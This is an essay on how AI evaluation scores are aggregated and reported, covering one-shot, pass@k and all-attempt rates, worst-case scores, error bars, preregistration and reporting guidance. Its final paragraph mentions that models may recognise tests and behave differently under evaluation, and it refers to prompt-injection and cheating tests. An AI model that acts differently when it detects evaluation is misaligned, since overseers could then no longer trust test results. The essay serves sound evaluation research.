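Expected harm can in principle account for a disaster by giving it a very large cost, but the result then depends on how often disasters occur, which nobody has measured. If a disaster would cost $10 million and none occurs in 520 independent test runs, the observed average cost is zero, while the 95% upper bound on the expected cost is $57,000 per run. Reporting the observed average as "expected harm" would hide nearly all of that uncertainty.

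Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues both that expected harm from known misalignment is low and, separately, that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm. It supports the second claim with different arguments for reversible and irreversible threats, which makes sense because monitoring that detects a problem after a few hours may be good enough for a reversible threat but useless against an irreversible one.

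A worst-case score has the same disadvantage as a count of broken scenarios: more testing can raise it but never lower it. A regulator that banned any model whose highest rate exceeded a limit would give developers a reason to test less. The regulator could avoid this by setting the number of scenarios and runs in advance, or by asking for the expected worst case at a stated number of queries, as Jones and colleagues do.

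## Checks that separate a fact about the model from an effect of the summary

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to handle refunds. It tests two agents on ten kinds of refund, with five runs of each, and counts the successes:

| Agent | Successes out of five on each of the ten tasks |
|---|---|
| V | 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 |
| W | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 0, 0 |

V succeeded in 80% of its runs and W in 72%, so someone reports that V is "more reliable". Six checks can help show whether this is a fact about the agents or an effect of taking the mean. Three use only the results the company already has.

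### Checks on existing results

The first check is to write out the claim with its scoring rule and number of attempts: "V succeeded in 80% of single attempts, averaged equally over ten tasks with five runs each." This takes one sentence and exposes words like "reliable" that the number doesn't support. The full rule for *scBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse gene activity in single cells, is also short. Each agent attempts each of 394 tasks three times, and the score is the mean of the three results on each task, then the mean over tasks with equal weights.

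Next, recompute the claim under other defensible rules:

| Rule | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate | 80% | 72% |
| Median of the per-task rates | 80% | 100% |
| pass@3 | 100% | 76% |
| All-3 rate | 43% | 70% |

V leads if one success in three attempts is enough, but W leads if all three must succeed, which is closer to what most people mean by "reliable". Scoring the same runs under both rules shows whether the ranking depends on the rule, and it takes little compute once the runs exist. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) used about 18,000 GPU hours to run its benchmarks, but only about five minutes on an ordinary processor to compare all its ways of scoring the results.

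Some claims about a model pass these checks. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) examined models that turn text into lists of numbers for search engines and other software to compare, and varied both the datasets and the way of combining scores. One model held up under these changes on all nine kinds of task in all five languages.

The next check is to look at the per-task rates. All of W's failures are on three kinds of refund, which the company could send to a person instead. This check catches averages that describe none of the tasks. It takes some reading time, and the reader has to allow for chance, which makes rates look uneven when there are few runs. If W had a 72% chance on every task, it would typically get five out of five on about two tasks in ten, and zero out of five on about one task in 600. Seven perfect scores and two zeros are therefore good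 evidence that W's chance of success differs between tasks.

### Checks that need more runs or more disclosure

The company could not have seen this pattern if it had run each task only once. Repeating runs catches the mistake of treating one success or failure as the agent's success rate on that task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, and the Princeton researchers use five per task. Five runs cost five times as much as one but are still too few for the standard estimate of an all-20 rate.

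The runs also have to be separate. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial of that attack, not a hundred.

Using the same number of attempts and the same settings for every model reveals score differences that come from the test, such as those in the comparison of 392 attempts with one. The evaluation software alone can change a score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites MMLU exam scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, from two different programs. This check requires rerunning other companies' models, which is impossible if a model is no longer available.

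Identical settings can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends always scoring answers in the same way but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators can then spend equal effort improving each model's prompt.

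The last check is to publish the result of every run, so that other people can catch mistakes the evaluator missed and recalculate the scores for their own mix of tasks. The twenty counts at the start of this section are enough to calculate the scores under all four rules, but a majority vote would also require the agents' answers. Every Eval Ever provides a shared format for such data, with an optional file for individual results.

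The main drawback of publishing the questions is that they can leak into training data. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the counts under task numbers and keeping the questions private, but outsiders then cannot check for faulty questions.

### Letting the decision choose the rule

The checks can leave an evaluator with several correct scores that disagree. The decision at stake often settles which one matters:

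| Decision | Rule that fits | What else the claim should include |
|---|---|---|
| Use a tool once per task | One-shot rate | The mix of tasks |
| Let an agent complete 20 steps unattended | All-20 rate | Whether the agent can repair its mistakes |
| Release a model that attackers can retry freely | Any-success rate | The number of attempts |
| Allow actions that could cause irreversible harm | The tail: the worst scenarios and outcomes | The number of scenarios and runs |

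An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 independent steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. To reach 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. These figures apply directly when the process repeats one task. If the steps differ, the chance of completing them all is the product of their separate success rates.

For the refund agents, even W's perfect record on seven tasks doesn't justify letting it process 20 refunds unsupervised. It succeeded 35 times out of 35, but an agent with a 92% success rate would do that about one time in 20, and would get through 20 refunds without a mistake only about 19% of the time. The company would need more runs before it could rely on W.

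Researchers at Princeton University similarly say that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that helps a person but too low for one that replaces a person. They tested 14 models and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability had improved only slightly. A higher success rate on single attempts is therefore weak evidence that an agent is ready to work unattended.

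They also warn that accuracy counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as the same kind of failure. In full records of customer-service tests, they found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations. A company choosing a refund agent would want to know the size of those errors as well as their number.

One product can need several rules. The refund company might use the all-20 rate to decide how many refunds to leave unsupervised, and the any-success rate to judge whether fraudsters could trick the agent.

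### Choosing a set-up when the decision leaves it open

Knowing which decision a test will inform doesn't always settle how to score it. For example, developers often choose training text by training a small model on each candidate and comparing the results. They want the text that will produce the best large model, but they still have to decide whether to average each small model's scores over prompts or use the score from the best prompt.

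Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text, using two set-ups with different question formats, metrics and ways of averaging tasks. The two set-ups gave different orders for 12 of the 15 pairs of models. Models trained on two sets of machine-translated text moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

Nobody knew which ranking was correct, so the researchers judged set-ups by three other criteria:

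- Monotonicity: a model's scores should rise as its training continues.
- Non-randomness: the best model's final score should be far above the score for guessing, compared with the usual variation between saved copies of a model.
- Ranking consistency: the order of the models should change little from one saved copy to the next.

They applied these criteria to 26 small models in four languages and to three larger models. For the small models, scoring the probability of the correct answer beat the alternatives in 93% of comparisons. For the larger models, the share fell to 63%, and accuracy became more useful. This fits the earlier evidence that all-or-nothing scoring hides progress until models are fairly good at a task.

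In 672 pairs of set-ups that differed only in whether they took the maximum or the mean over several prompts, the maximum did better on non-randomness in 80% of cases. The mean did better on monotonicity in 58% of cases, and slightly better on ranking consistency.

Part of the maximum's advantage over the mean comes from picking the highest of several scores that vary by chance. If a model guesses the answers to 100 questions with four options each, its average score is 25%, but its best score over five independent prompts will average about 30%. Comparing that 30% with the 25% expected from guessing makes the model look as if it knows some of the answers. In Qian's data, the maximum was already 3.0 points above the mean when the models had completed 2% of their training, compared with 5.3 points at the end.

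Trying a scoring rule on a model with no ability can easily reveal whether the rule gives some models a head start. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, did this with bits per byte, a common measure of how well a model predicts text. They used untrained models that gave every token the same probability, and varied only the vocabulary (the list of tokens a model can use). On MMLU, the correct answers scored from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte, while accuracy stayed at 23%. None of the models had learned anything, so the differences came from the vocabulary.

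The three criteria favour a clear signal, but Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a set-up could do well on all three while measuring only a narrow ability. For instance, scores on a punctuation test might rise steadily and rank models consistently without showing which model reasons best.

### What error bars leave out

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that evaluators report the statistical uncertainty in their scores. This is good advice for handling sampling noise, but an error bar only describes uncertainty about the chosen estimand, which may be the wrong one.

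If the company tested V and W on 1,000 tasks and found the same pattern, V would lead by 8 points on the one-shot rate, give or take about 3, but W would still lead by 27 points on the all-3 rate.

To calculate the right error bar, an evaluator must first decide whether to estimate accuracy on a fixed benchmark or on the larger set of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* shows that the usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives intervals that are too wide for accuracy on the fixed benchmark. The formula is valid for accuracy on the larger set.

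### Picking the flattering rule

The danger of recalculating a score under many rules is that people will publish whichever result they like. Using correct figures from the same 100 runs, V's developer could advertise 80% against 72%, and W's could advertise 70% against 43%.

Comparing agents under more rules also creates more chances for a false result. If two agents were equally good, ten unrelated rules, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, would give about a 40% chance of at least one. Real rules overlap because they use the same data, so the risk is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

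The usual safeguard is to choose the main summary rule in advance and report the others as checks. NAAIMES describes preregistration, in which researchers agree on their approach before collecting data, as best practice. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, publicly registered its analysis plan and lists where it departed from it. The paper dates the registration to before its release as a preprint. This is weaker than registering before data collection, because researchers could in principle write a plan after seeing their results.

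If evaluators don't know enough to choose an aggregation rule in advance, they can choose it using one set of questions and report results on another. NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and other settings, and keeping the rest for the final score. The same split would work for choosing the rule, although the smaller final set gives wider error bars.

Preregistration prevents people from choosing a rule because of its result, but it doesn't make the rule suitable. If a company commits itself to the one-shot rate and then leaves the agent unattended, its result will be honest but won't measure what matters for that use. The company should therefore identify the decision the test will inform, then choose a rule that suits it, and only then run the test.

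### What reporting guidance asks for

The 2026 guidance from NAAIMES is the closest thing to a common standard for reporting how results are combined. It notes that pass@k, a majority vote and the mean over attempts measure different things, and tells evaluators to document both the metric and the aggregation method. It also recommends choosing statistics to suit the purpose, such as mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk.

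This advice is for outside evaluators and has no means of enforcement. It mainly covers automated capability tests and excludes red-team tests, agent evaluations and propensity evaluations. It therefore doesn't directly apply to attack success rates, time horizons or cheating rates, where the number of attempts and the mix of tasks have caused much of the confusion.

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidelines, also voluntary, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to Princeton's comment, the draft advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals. The Princeton researchers want it to also recommend reporting the worst outcomes and how much results vary between runs of the same task.

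Current practice falls far short of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When a developer and an outside group had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these settings, and the outside groups' records contained about 17% of them on average.

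Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, so readers can rarely compare an outside score with the developer's. The database had no link to a preregistered plan for any of the 635 benchmarks, though some plans may exist that nobody entered.

Safety reports have similar gaps. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm measure reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. Kaur's proposed template would require both counts in the same unit, so that nobody could divide a number of prompts by a number of responses.

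### Can an aggregate be a property of a model?

Kaur holds that a harm rate describes the model, the method of provoking harm, the scoring rule, the threat and the sampling together.

Another view is that a simple measure is worth using if it predicts new cases, even if nobody can say exactly what it measures. Sohl-Dickstein's willingness to extrapolate from error-incoherence relies on something like this. Kaur cites a stricter version from medicine, where doctors can substitute another measure for the outcome they care about only if it predicts that outcome in the patients concerned.

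Fragility is a useful test of both views. A wine glass in a padded box is fragile even though nothing is breaking it. Its fragility shows only under certain conditions, such as a fall, but it is a real property of the glass.

A breakage rate, by contrast, depends on the height of the drop, the floor and whether a chip counts as a break, so Kaur is right about rates. But "this kind of glass breaks in 90% of one-metre drops onto concrete" still describes the glass, because a steel cup dropped the same way would survive. Likewise, "the model complied with 2% of these requests on a single attempt" is a fact about the model as long as the conditions are stated.

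Kaur's argument is compatible with such underlying properties. Kaur distinguishes a model that refuses particular wordings from one that avoids the harm however the request is phrased, and only the second has a property comparable to the steel cup's toughness.

A description of a model can leave out the test conditions if it predicts how the model will behave under other conditions. People call a glass fragile without saying how far it has to fall because glasses that break in one accident tend to break in others. If a glass survived every fall but cracked in hot water, "fragile" would be too vague to be much use. "Safe" would be just as vague for Google's newest Gemini models, given their mixed results in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection and cheating.

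The predictions also have to work among the cases people want to tell apart. Two measures can agree closely across models of very different sizes but disagree about models of the same size. Schaeffer and Koyejo re-examined a correlation of 0.989 that other researchers had used to support a measure for comparing vocabularies. The data mixed models of very different sizes, and larger models did better on both measures. When they removed the differences between sizes, the correlation fell to 0.057.

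Averages over unlike conditions are the least reliable guide to results under other conditions. If half the drops are from one centimetre and half from two metres, a type of glass might break in 50% of them, but we shouldn't expect a 50% rate at either height. The 50% depends on both the glass and the mix of heights. Predicting the average for another mix requires the breakage rate at each height. Likewise, predicting a model's average score on another mix of tasks requires its success rate on each task.

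Both views have trouble with an object that changes when someone tests it. A glass that hardened in laboratories would pass every drop test there, and each pass would correctly predict the next, but it would still break at home. NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when the input suggests an evaluation, and that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Running more of the same tests wouldn't solve this problem. Evaluators would need tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, or records of its ordinary use.
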